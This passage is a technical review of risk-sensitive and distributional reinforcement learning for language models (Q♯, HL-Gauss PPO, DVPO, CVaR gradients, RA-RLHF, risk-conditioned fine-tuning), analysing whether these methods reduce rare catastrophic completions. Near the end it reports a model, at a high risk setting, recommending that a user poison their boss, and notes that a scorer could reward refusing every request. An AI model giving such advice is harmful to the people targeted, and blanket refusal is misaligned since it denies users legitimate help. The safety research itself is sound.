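The reference model always finishes the answer, so the critic's target stays the same throughout training, whereas a PPO critic's target changes with the policy. The guided policy writes the opening so that the critic also trains on the kinds of prefixes it will be used to evaluate. The KL weight β does not appear in the critic's loss, so the same critic can be used with a range of β values.

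Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on mathematics problems, using a one-billion-parameter critic to guide Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They compared it with controlled decoding, an earlier method that multiplies each token's probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where Q is the reference model's mean score after that token. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, Llama 3 8B answered 69.1% correctly on its own, 77.8% with controlled decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. The KL divergence from the reference model was 6.39 for controlled decoding and 2.65 for Q♯. On the harder MATH problems, Q♯ raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9% to 46.7% and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 60.6% to 63.1%.

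The scores in these experiments were pass or fail, so the critic predicted only a probability of success, which is also the mean score. The results therefore do not test whether the critic learned the tail of a distribution. "Distributional" here means training with cross-entropy instead of squared error. In validation tests, that change alone added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH, less than the gain from labelling every prefix after the switching point instead of just one.

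Q♯ also has a convergence guarantee, which requires only that the critic's network be able to represent the true distribution. The guarantee bounds the shortfall from the optimal average penalised reward, and the bound is tighter when the reference model's scores vary little. For pass-or-fail tasks, the bound depends on (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of success, so it is tightest for a model that almost always succeeds. But a one-in-a-thousand failure contributes little to the average, and the bound also grows with the number of possible tokens, which is more than 100,000 for Llama 3.

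### Why Q♯ favours a good upper tail

Because the exponential grows so quickly, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ depends mostly on the best scores. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two branches. The left branch always scores 0.1. In the right branch, the reference model scores 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.05. If β = 0.1 and the reference model takes each branch half the time, controlled decoding compares the means and goes left 62% of the time. Q♯ compares the averages of $e^{R/\beta}$, which are about 2.7 on the left and 1,102 on the right, so it goes right 99.8% of the time.

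Going right carries little risk because the policy also controls the next choice, where more than 99.9% of the time it picks the path that scores 1. The reference model's 5% chance of success shows that a good continuation exists, and the guided policy can select it.

For the same reason, Q♯ does little to avoid a risky choice early in an answer. The earlier model opens with "Sure" 98% of the time and then always earns 1. Otherwise it opens with "Well" and then earns −100 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. With β = 1, the average of $e^{R}$ after "Well" is 95% of the average after "Sure", so "Well" keeps 95% of its odds. It would keep the same 95% if the disaster scored −1,000,000. Controlled decoding instead uses the mean reward, which is −4.05 after "Well", so it would open with "Well" only about once in 7,600 answers.

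With a perfect critic, Q♯ loses nothing by opening with "Well", since it can steer away from the disaster at a later token. This depends on the critic detecting the danger at that later token. Controlled decoding is less likely to open with "Well" because it scores the first token as if the unguided reference model will write the rest.

### A risk-averse use of the same critic

Q♯ already learns the distribution needed to compute the CVaR optimum token by token. The formula from the previous section takes a different average over that distribution, giving each possible score z the weight $e^{-(b-z)_+/(\alpha\beta)}$ instead of $e^{z/\beta}$. The critic's prediction for the prompt alone is enough to choose the threshold b. This combination has been derived but not tested, and Zhou and colleagues mention risk-sensitive versions of Q♯ only as future work.

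Suppose that a model is equally likely to open boldly or cautiously. Cautious answers always score 1. Bold answers score 3 with probability 0.1, −1 with probability 0.1, and 1 otherwise, so they too have a mean of 1. With β = 1 and α = 0.01, the best threshold is b = 1:

| Policy | Opens boldly | Scores 3 | Scores 1 | Scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Q♯ | 61% | 29% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
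| CVaR weights | 47% | 5.3% | 94.7% | practically 0 |

Compared with the reference model, Q♯ opens boldly more often because of the chance of a 3, while the CVaR rule opens boldly slightly less often because of the chance of a −1. Lowering β in Q♯ would also remove the answers that score −1, but it would move nearly all the probability to answers that score 3.

When αβ is small, the CVaR weight is close to 1 for scores of at least b and close to 0 for most scores below b. Its average is then roughly the probability that the reference model's continuation from this token scores at least b, so the critic mainly has to predict which prefixes lead to low-scoring answers.

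Small errors in that prediction limit the benefit. In the example, the exact formula reduces the probability of a score of −1 to about 10⁻⁸⁸. But if a token makes a bad score certain and the critic still predicts a 1% chance of a good one, the token keeps about 1% of its odds, and the failure becomes only about 100 times rarer. The bins near b also need to be narrow. With αβ = 0.01, a score just 0.05 below b has a weight of less than 1%, so a wide bin could group acceptable and rejected answers together.

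The training data would also need to change. In their mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues drew 16 answers per question and discarded questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong. If each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic, this filter would discard more than 98% of prompts. The openings in step 1 should also come from the risk-averse policy, so that the critic is accurate on the prefixes this policy reaches.

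### Better averages from a categorical critic

PPO can use a distributional critic without any other change by computing advantages from only the mean of the predicted distribution. HL-Gauss PPO, which Zhou, Li and colleagues introduced in *Start Classifying* (2026), works this way. Its critic predicts probabilities for 101 bins and learns by cross-entropy. To create each training target, the method takes a single estimated return and spreads it over neighbouring bins with a bell curve.

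The experiments isolate this change well because every version of PPO used the same actor loss and sampling procedure. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with pass-or-fail scores and evaluated it on five sets of competition problems, with 256 answers per problem. In the table, avg@256 is the average percentage of correct answers, and pass@256 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer.

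| Critic | avg@256 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error (ordinary PPO) | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, for success and failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, target in a single bin | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, target split between two neighbours | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, target spread by a bell curve (HL-Gauss) | 18.74 | 48.06 |

If returns can only be 0 or 1, two bins can represent the whole return distribution. The two-bin critic still had slightly lower average accuracy than the ordinary critic, so the improvement in average accuracy cannot come from modelling the distribution more completely. How the target is spread seems to matter more. *Start Classifying* presents the technique as an easier way to learn a good average, and explicitly not as a distributional policy method.

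HL-Gauss did make the critic's average predictions more accurate. The researchers estimated the true chance of success at thousands of prefixes by sampling 256 continuations from each. Measured against these estimates, the squared error of the predicted probabilities was 19.4% lower for HL-Gauss than for ordinary PPO. The largest gain was at prefixes where success was less likely than failure, where the ordinary critic tended to overestimate the chance of success. On one set of problems, the average advantage with the ordinary critic was 0.23 for correct answers and −0.60 for wrong ones, compared with about 0.46 and −0.46 with HL-Gauss.

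When a value model overrates a prefix that will probably fail, a rare success from that prefix gives a weaker training signal. Correcting this may explain why pass@256 rose so much. The gains also appeared on a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, where avg@256 rose from 15.33 to 17.18, and in a search task, where accuracy rose from 44.91% to 47.13%. Safety developers face the opposite problem, since their prefixes nearly always lead to good answers and very occasionally to terrible ones. Better calibration could help there too, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

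### Quantile arithmetic in DVPO

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) designed their critic around risk. The critic predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each token, averaged over three output layers to reduce noise. They wanted to make training robust to errors in the reward, so "risk" here mostly means the risk of learning from a wrong score.

Like many versions of PPO, DVPO computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). This method adds up the critic's one-step errors, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where V is the predicted return, and discounts later errors by a factor γλ per step. In this formula λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the advantage depends only on the prediction at the next prefix, and at λ = 1 it depends on the final score. DVPO applies the same formula to each quantile separately:

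$$A_j(s)=r+\gamma\,\theta_j(s')-\theta_j(s)+\gamma\lambda\,A_j(s'),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the j-th predicted quantile. It then averages the 200 results and passes the average to the actor.

Because the formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, averaging its output over the quantiles gives the same number as applying it to the average quantile. An ordinary critic that predicted the same averages would therefore produce the same policy update. The quantiles can affect the actor only by changing what the critic's network learns, and therefore the averages it predicts.

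Subtracting matching quantiles gives the distribution of the difference between two returns only if the returns always rise and fall together. Suppose two returns are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their matching quantiles are equal, so the subtraction always gives 0. If the returns were independent, the difference would be −1 a quarter of the time and 1 another quarter. The mean is 0 in both cases, so the assumption does not directly bias the average passed to the actor.

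Depending on λ, it can do harm through the critic's training target, which is the current quantiles plus the advantages. At λ = 1, without discounting, the critic's quantiles cancel and the target at every level is the sampled score, which is valid for quantile regression. At λ = 0, the target for each quantile is the matching quantile at the next prefix, which gives wrong estimates.

The model that opens with "Sure" or "Well" shows why. The 1% quantile is 1 after "Sure" and −100 after "Well". Because the model opens with "Well" in 2% of answers, the 1% quantile of these targets is −100. The critic learns this value for the start of the answer, although the correct value is 1 because only one answer in 1,000 fails. The same error affects every quantile up to the 2% level. The critic's average for the start falls to −1.02 instead of 0.899, and this wrong average does reach the actor. QR-DQN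 avoids the problem by comparing each predicted quantile with every quantile of the target, whereas DVPO's main loss compares only matching quantiles.

### What the tail losses do

DVPO adds several terms to the critic's loss that treat the two tails differently. One is the squared difference between the average of the lowest tenth of the predicted quantiles and that of the target. Another penalises the critic's lowest quantiles only if they are more spread out than the target's, and its highest quantiles only if they are less spread out. Zhu and colleagues say the aim is to contract the lower tail to suppress noise while keeping the upper tail wide for exploration.

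Contracting the lower tail is a questionable goal for catastrophic completions. At λ = 1, the target is a single score, so the spread penalty discourages any variation among the lowest quantiles. The squared error is also smallest when the average of the lowest tenth equals the overall mean. For policy A, with its one-in-a-thousand score of −100, the true average of the lowest tenth is −0.01, and the squared error pulls the prediction up towards 0.899. The main quantile loss pulls it back down, so the prediction settles between the two values. The pull towards the mean is useful if the −100 is a scoring error, but it also applies when the −100 is a real catastrophe.

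*DFPO*, a later method by the same group (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed list of quantiles with a flow model. Its critic moves random numbers along learned paths until together they resemble samples of the return. It then sorts 50 samples and applies the same quantile-by-quantile subtraction. If the actor receives the average, as in DVPO, its update still depends only on the critic's means. DFPO has similar tail losses and adds a term that pulls the samples towards their predicted mean, which also narrows the distribution.

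### Results under noisy rewards

Both methods were tested on an assistant that answers phone calls on a user's behalf, using a reward model that often made mistakes. GPT-4o graded whether the assistant completed the task, dealt with the caller's specific questions and communicated well. The figures below average these grades over five types of call. The DVPO comparison limited the number of training steps because some methods got worse with more training, while the DFPO comparison used 1,000 steps.

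| Method | DVPO comparison | DFPO comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.26% | 86.26% |
| PPO | 85.20% | 61.55% |
| GRPO | 28.75% | 27.82% |
| Reinforce++ (another method without a critic) | 83.85% | 81.15% |
| DVPO or DFPO | 86.79% | 87.31% |

DVPO scored 1.6 points higher than PPO, but only half a point higher than the untrained starting point. PPO did better on healthcare calls, with 90.87% against 87.67%. These results are better evidence that the new critics prevent damage from noisy rewards than that they improve the model much. Preventing damage was a substantial benefit in the longer training run, where PPO's score fell by a quarter.

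The researchers also trained on science and mathematics questions, using the model's own majority answers as imperfect labels. After science training, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 37.34% for PPO, 39.63% for DVPO and 40.25% for DFPO. Much of DVPO's lead comes from small competition sets. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, DVPO scored 56.67% and PPO 51.67%, a difference of one and a half problems.

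The tests of individual components are more informative about distributional learning. With quantile regression alone, DVPO reached 36.63%, below ordinary PPO. Keeping the three output layers consistent raised this to 38.02%, and adding the tail averages raised it to 38.42%. Of the later additions, the terms that control the shape of the tails helped most, adding about one point. In DFPO, adding the loss on the tail averages changed accuracy from 38.32% to 38.35%, while making the flow paths consistent added about a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from constraints that stabilised the quantile critic, which was not enough by itself.

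### Letting the tail reach the actor

In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues present DistRLVR, which uses more than the mean of the predicted distribution. Its critic predicts both bins and quantiles, and the method reshapes the advantages to amplify what the abstract calls "informative tails". They report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on mathematics benchmarks.

To make a model more cautious, such a method would need to amplify the lower tail specifically, so that it gives more weight to rare failures on problems the model nearly always solves. On hard problems, the informative rare event is a correct answer, and giving it more weight encourages exploration. The improvements from DistRLVR include pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which suggests that rare successes contribute substantially to its gains.

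*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single statistic, without a critic, to reinforce successes on hard prompts and penalize failures on easy ones. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average of its group, while this method compares it with the group's quantile at a chosen level K. With pass-or-fail scores, this quantile is 0 if the success rate is at most 1 − K, and 1 if it is higher. With K = 0.4, for example, a prompt that the model solves 30% of the time has a baseline of 0, so only correct answers get a non-zero advantage. At a success rate of 90%, the baseline is 1, so only incorrect answers do.

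The second case resembles per-prompt CVaR, which also produces no update from a prompt until its failure rate drops below α. In safety training, the quantile baseline would base the whole update for a mostly safe prompt on its harmful completions, but, as with GRPO, only if the group contained at least one.

*DisPPO* (2026), whose authors include some of the researchers behind HL-Gauss PPO, is closer to classical distributional learning. It fits quantiles of the full return within PPO, so each step in an answer has a range of possible results instead of one estimate. Its summary reports improvements over strong existing methods in mathematics, database queries, tool use and training on human preferences, with a small training overhead, and attributes them to clearer feedback about which parts of the reasoning help. Clearer feedback could come from more accurate estimates of the mean as well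 as from direct use of the spread, so the improvements are not evidence of risk aversion.

### No measurement of catastrophic completions

These studies all report ordinary performance, such as the share of correct answers or completed calls. None reports a rate of catastrophic completions, and the failures they count are common. Even at its best competition average, HL-Gauss PPO gets more than 80% of answers wrong. A method could improve all of these figures while making a one-in-a-thousand harm slightly more frequent.

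The sampling in the HL-Gauss experiments would suit a first test. With 256 completions per prompt, a harm with a one in 1,000 chance per completion would appear at least once for about 23% of prompts. A safety evaluation would score each prompt by its worst completion, instead of its best as pass@256 does.

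## CVaR policy gradients applied to language models

A developer can optimise CVaR without a distributional critic by updating the policy on the worst of its sampled answers. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the weight that each of those answers should get. Two language-model methods build on this idea. Chaudhary and colleagues developed RA-RLHF, a risk-averse form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu and colleagues developed a risk-conditioned fine-tuning method.

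### The gradient and its baseline

Let p(r) be the probability density of the return under the current policy, b its α-quantile, and ∇ the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The tail below b has probability α under every policy. If a change to the parameters adds probability below b, then b itself must fall to compensate:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{b}\nabla p(r)\,dr+p(b)\,\nabla b=0.$$

CVaR is the integral of r·p(r) over the same tail, divided by α. Its derivative has the same two parts, each multiplied by the return, and the equation above removes the unknown ∇b:

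$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{b}r\,\nabla p(r)\,dr+b\,p(b)\,\nabla b\Big]=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{b}(r-b)\,\nabla p(r)\,dr.$$

Since ∇p equals p∇log p, the last integral is an average that a program can estimate from samples. For completions y of prompts x, it becomes

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)_+\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

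Holding b fixed in the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives the same result. Only completions that score below b contribute to the gradient, each in proportion to its shortfall.

To estimate the gradient, the algorithm sorts N sampled returns, sets b to the αN-th lowest, and averages over the lowest αN samples, weighting each by its shortfall below b. Suppose policy A, which earns −100 once in a thousand completions and 1 otherwise, writes 1,000 completions that include one catastrophe. At α = 0.01, b is the tenth-lowest return, which is 1. The catastrophe has a shortfall of 101 and the other 999 completions have none, so the update acts only on the catastrophic completion, making it less likely. That completion's weight is 100 times what it would be in an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of 1.

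An ordinary policy gradient can use any constant as its baseline, because subtracting a constant from all the returns leaves the expected update unchanged, but the CVaR gradient requires b. If every completion scores between 1 and 10, weighting the worst tenth by their raw scores makes them more likely, because all the weights are positive. Tamar and colleagues show that such an estimator does not approach the true gradient as the number of samples grows, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. With b as the baseline, the only bias comes from estimating b, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. They prove that gradient ascent with this baseline converges to a local optimum if the returns have a continuous distribution, and they use it to train a risk-sensitive Tetris player.

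### When the tail contains no successes

Every weight in the formula is zero or negative, so the update can make bad completions less likely but never directly reinforces a good one. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

They illustrate it with a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is on duty in 20% of runs and imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points. This route has a better average return than the long route but a worse CVaR. At α = 5%, the update uses only the worst 5% of runs in a batch, which are those that met the guard or never reached the target. Successful runs by the long route score too high to be included, so the agent cannot learn from them.

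The gradient can even vanish. At one point in standard CVaR training, 90% of the agent's runs reached neither the guard nor the target and ended with the same low return. The threshold b then equals that return, no run has a shortfall, and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction w of runs share the lowest return, and w is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

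$$n\,e^{-2N(w-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 runs per batch, α = 0.05 and w = 0.25, that is below one in ten million even over a million updates.

Language models can get stuck in the same way if the scorer gives every harmful completion the same minimum score, as with the pass-or-fail rewards discussed earlier. If 5% of completions are harmful and α = 0.01, the expected gradient is zero.

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), has two remedies. The first is to start training at a risk level of 1, where the update is an ordinary policy gradient, and gradually lower it to the target α, so that the agent learns how to succeed before it concentrates on failures. The second is to sample dangerous conditions more often. In the maze, the training program makes the guard more likely to appear and the penalty larger. For a self-driving car, it could collect more data at hazardous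 hours. The cross-entropy method, a statistical technique, keeps adjusting the sampling towards conditions that produce returns near the worst fraction α. CeSoR then multiplies each run's contribution by its original probability divided by its new one, so that the update still reflects the original task. If the program could sample exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, enough to make up for the data that CVaR training discards.

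In the maze, standard CVaR training failed and CeSoR learned the long route. On all three test problems (the maze, driving and server allocation), CeSoR learned faster than standard CVaR training and reached both a higher average and a higher CVaR.

In language-model training, the developer controls the prompt, so CeSoR's sampler would translate directly into oversampling prompts that tend to elicit harmful outputs and correcting for their true frequency. This would help less with a harmful completion that appears once in ten thousand answers to an ordinary prompt, because that risk comes from which tokens are sampled.

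### RA-RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues adopt CeSoR's schedule but not its sampler. Their method runs as follows:

1. Start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text, so that good continuations are common from the beginning.
2. Draw a batch of prompts, write one completion for each, and score the completions with a fixed classifier.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring completions and discard the rest.
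4. Update the policy and the critic with PPO on the completions that remain, including the KL penalty.
5. Repeat with a smaller share of the batch, according to the schedule.

The main film-review runs lasted 194 iterations with 128 prompts each. The first 30 iterations used every completion. The share used then fell steadily to α = 40%, or 52 completions, at iteration 185. Over the whole run, the updates used nearly three quarters of the data. In the runs on toxic comments, α was 20%, which left 26 completions per batch at the end. Both values of α are much closer to ordinary training than to a focus on one-in-a-thousand failures.

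RA-RLHF also differs from Tamar and colleagues' gradient in its baseline, which is the PPO critic's prediction instead of b. The code then shifts the advantages so that they average zero over the completions it kept, so some of the worst completions in the batch become more likely.

For a prompt whose completions all fall in the tail, the choice of baseline does not change the expected gradient. It does matter for a prompt whose completions usually score well. Suppose the only completions of such a prompt to enter the tail are catastrophes scoring −100. A critic trained only on the tail would learn to predict −100, so the advantages would shrink towards zero and the update would stop discouraging the catastrophes. With a baseline of b = 1, each catastrophe would have an advantage of −101. The published experiments do not isolate this effect.

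### Results on small models

The experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In the film-review task, the model continues the opening of a review and earns a higher score the more positive the continuation is. The two toxicity tasks use openings from Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and from web text (RealToxicityPrompts), and reward non-toxic continuations. The table gives average scores on the worst test prompts, where higher is better:

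| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF does best in every row. The GPT-2 figures average three training runs. On film reviews, the standard deviations were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, so the gain of 0.72 is promising but imprecise. On the toxicity tasks, the standard deviations were below 0.08, and the gains are clear. The GPT-J comparison comes from a single run that used batches of eight and stopped after 70% of the training data.

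Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts (here, positive reviews), rose from 44.3 under ordinary RLHF to 47.4 under RA-RLHF for GPT-2, and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

The "worst prompts" are those whose own text the classifier scores low, such as review openings at or below −2.5. The test therefore measures average behaviour on hostile openings, not the worst completions, so a model could improve on it while its rarest outputs became worse. Completions that make no sense can also score well. For example, one opening calls the film awful and the plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting", and RA-RLHF earns a good score by continuing with "was fantastic and I loved".

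RA-RLHF also improved the average over all prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on film reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, with one run each. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews, the average rose further, from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity increased from 46.3 to 48.6. A method that sacrificed average performance to protect the tail would have reduced the average in both comparisons. Ordinary training probably had not converged, and RA-RLHF concentrated its updates on the prompts with the most room for improvement while moving further from the original model. The results are useful, but they are better evidence of an improved training curriculum than of risk aversion.

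### Hard prompts and bad completions

RA-RLHF ranks completions of different prompts against each other, so its tail is the worst outcomes across all prompts, which may all come from hard prompts. Liu and colleagues instead compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results. They describe RA-RLHF's objective in the same per-prompt form, but its algorithm draws only one completion per prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of a bad completion from that of a hard prompt.

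An example shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose that 80% of prompts are easy and earn a score of 2, except for 5% of completions that score −2. The other 20% of prompts are hard, and their completions score −3 or −5 with equal chance. At α = 0.2, two possible improvements have these effects:

| Objective | Now | After removing the bad completions of easy prompts | After raising every score on hard prompts by 1 |
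|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Average of per-prompt CVaRs | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Hard prompts occupy the whole tail in the pooled objective, so fixing the easy prompts does not improve it, although the same fix improves the per-prompt objective the most.

Severity can change this, because bad completions of easy prompts would enter the pooled tail first if they scored −100. Pooling leaves a harmful completion out of the tail only when completions of hard prompts routinely score worse, which depends on the scorer. A sentiment classifier that rates a gloomy film review below polite but dangerous advice would put the wrong completions in the tail.

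As with the pass-or-fail rewards described earlier, if all harmful answers get the same score, the per-prompt objective does not reward a modest reduction in harmful answers on a prompt that often elicits them. At α = 0.01, the pooled objective still rewards this reduction, as long as harmful answers make up less than 1% of all answers across prompts.

### Robustness to a different mix of prompts

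Pooled CVaR also limits how far the average score can fall if the mix of prompts changes in deployment. CVaR is the lowest average that an adversary can force by multiplying probabilities by up to 1/α, so the average score cannot fall below the pooled CVaR as long as no prompt becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. In the example, α is 0.2 and the pooled CVaR is −4, so the average is at least −4 for any mix in which no prompt is more than five times as common as before. The worst such mix consists entirely of hard prompts and averages exactly −4.

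Motivated by this concern, distributionally robust RLHF trains a model to do well under the worst prompt distribution in some set around the training distribution. If the set allows any prompt to become up to 1/α times as common, the objective is the CVaR of the prompts' average scores. Unlike pooled CVaR, this objective averages over each prompt's completions before taking the tail. If the model behaved like policy A on every prompt, each prompt would have an average of 0.899, and changing the mix of prompts could not lower that. The robust objective at α = 0.01 would therefore be 0.899, whereas the pooled CVaR is −9.1 because it also gives more weight to the bad completions.

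The guarantee does not cover prompts absent from the training distribution, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards). The training probability of such a prompt is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 100 or by the larger factor that a smaller α allows.

### A learned threshold for each prompt

The model of Liu and colleagues takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the risk level when using it. Estimating the tail for each prompt requires several completions of that prompt. Each training step takes eight prompts, assigns each a random α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and samples 32 completions per prompt. At α = 0.1, about three of each prompt's completions fall in the tail.

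Three samples are a poor basis for estimating a quantile, so a small network learns the threshold b from the prompt and α. For a completion whose return after the KL penalty is G, the network's update moves b in proportion to

$$1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf 1\{G\le b\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This update is the basic quantile-regression update described earlier, divided by α, so b settles at the α-quantile. The network can also generalize across similar prompts.

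The policy update multiplies each completion's ∇log π by

$$b-\frac{(b-G)_+}{\alpha}-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf 1\{G\le b\}.$$

The b at the start averages to zero, and the middle term is the shortfall weight from Tamar and colleagues. The last term appears because G includes the KL penalty and so depends directly on the policy. In average-reward training this term would apply to every completion and average to zero, but here it applies only in the tail, where it has the same effect as adding β to every shortfall.

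Liu and colleagues make the model respond to α by adding five sets of small trainable corrections to its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A second small network converts α into a mixture of the five sets. The additions amount to about 1% of the 70 million parameters in Pythia-70M. This method worked better than describing the desired risk level in the prompt.

Their analysis proves convergence to a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves the objective, but it doesn't prove convergence to the best policy. It also bounds the error at risk levels between the trained ones if the policy changes smoothly with α. Both results weaken for rare events. The bound on the variance of the threshold's gradient grows with the inverse square of the smallest α, so lowering that α from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the bound by 100.

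### What caution costs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, on RealToxicityPrompts and on a harm task with questions from 19 categories such as violence and theft. For each test prompt they sampled 64 completions and averaged the worst fraction α, so unlike the RA-RLHF tests, these measure bad completions of each prompt. The baselines include RA-RLHF models trained at a single risk level. The table gives scores for Pythia-70M at two risk levels that were not among the five used to train the conditioned model:

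| Model | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Harm task, worst 20% | Harm task, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 0.68 | 0.91 | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model nearly matches separate models trained for each level. On film reviews, when evaluated at α = 0.8, where the score is close to a plain average, training at 0.1 gives 0.79 and training at 0.9 gives 0.89. The standard deviations over five runs are about 0.25, so the gap could be noise, although the same ordering appears with the larger Pythia-2.8B. The effect on the worst 20% is much larger and in the opposite direction, with training at 0.1 more than doubling the score.

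The harm task shows no such tradeoff. Training at 0.1 beats training at 0.9 even when the test covers the worst 80% of completions, and the same is true on RealToxicityPrompts. Caution could still make answers less useful, which the harm score does not measure. A model that refused every request could score very well.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raise the same concern. On the harm task, the conditioned version scored 8.68 on the worst 20% and 9.44 on the worst 80%, again about the same as separately trained models (8.63 and 9.42). Those scores are within 0.25 of Pythia-70M's, although the Llama model has over 100 times as many parameters. A scorer that gives such different models similar scores probably misses most of what makes an answer good.

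The risk setting, α, changes the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues kept the test fixed at the worst 20% and found that raising the α given to Pythia-70M from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered its harm score from 8.55 to 6.12. In an example from Pythia-2.8B, a user asks how to poison their boss. At α = 0.2, the model refuses and suggests legal advice or a new job. At α = 0.8, it calls the idea illegal and dangerous but then recommends doing it under professional supervision.

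Liu and colleagues ran RA-RLHF from its public code with default settings, which select from a pooled batch, and tested it on per-prompt CVaR. It scored about as well as the method designed for per-prompt CVaR. The theoretical difference between pooled and per-prompt tails therefore seems to matter little on these tasks at risk levels between 0.1 and 0.9.

### A low return without harm

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to G, which includes the KL penalty, so a completion can land in the tail because it is unusual for the reference model. For example, if a 50-token refusal has R = 1 and its tokens are on average 1.8 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference model, then with the paper's β of 0.05 the penalty is about 1.5 and G is about −0.5. A harmful answer with R = 0, whose probability has not changed since training began, has G = 0. The update therefore treats the refusal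 as the worse outcome.

RA-RLHF avoids part of this problem because it ranks completions by the classifier's score, so the penalty affects the size of the update but not which completions enter the tail. For Liu and colleagues' objective, the confusion becomes more likely as training succeeds, since a safer policy must move away from a reference model that gives harmful answers. The evaluations use R alone, so the reported gains are real improvements in the score, but training does not optimise the tail of harm.

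### Risk-seeking training for reasoning

Work on mathematical reasoning uses similar formulas for the opposite purpose. There, the valuable rare event is a correct answer to a hard problem, and developers want more of it. RS-GRPO, a risk-sensitive variant of GRPO, replaces the average reward with entropic risk whose sign is reversed:

$$\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa R}\big],\qquad \kappa>0.$$

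This value lies between the average and the maximum reward, and approaches the maximum as κ grows. With pass-or-fail scores and κ = 2, a small improvement in the success rate counts about 3.0 times as much as in average-reward training on a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and 0.44 times as much on one it solves 99% of the time. With per-prompt CVaR at α = 0.05, the corresponding weights are 0 and 20.

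Quantile Advantage Estimation, the method of Wu and colleagues described earlier, is risk-seeking in this sense only on prompts with a low success rate.

Applying a risk-seeking objective to a graded safety score could be harmful. In the earlier example, cautious answers always score 1, while bold answers average 1 but occasionally score 3 or −1. With κ = 2, the risk-seeking formula gives a bold answer a value of about 1.9, while the bold answer's CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1.

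## Token-level risk measures and constraints on the whole cost distribution

The CVaR methods described so far score finished completions and then train on the worst ones. Another line of work applies a nested risk measure at every token while the model learns from pairs of completions that people have ranked. A third keeps Safe RLHF's separate cost model but compares whole cost distributions instead of limiting the average cost.

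### Caution that compounds

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Ra-DPO, a token-level method, in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. They chose nested risk because it has a Bellman equation and because the best policy under static risk may depend on the history. In text, however, every state already contains the whole history. Nested risk is also usually more conservative than static risk, and this extra caution becomes extreme over many tokens.

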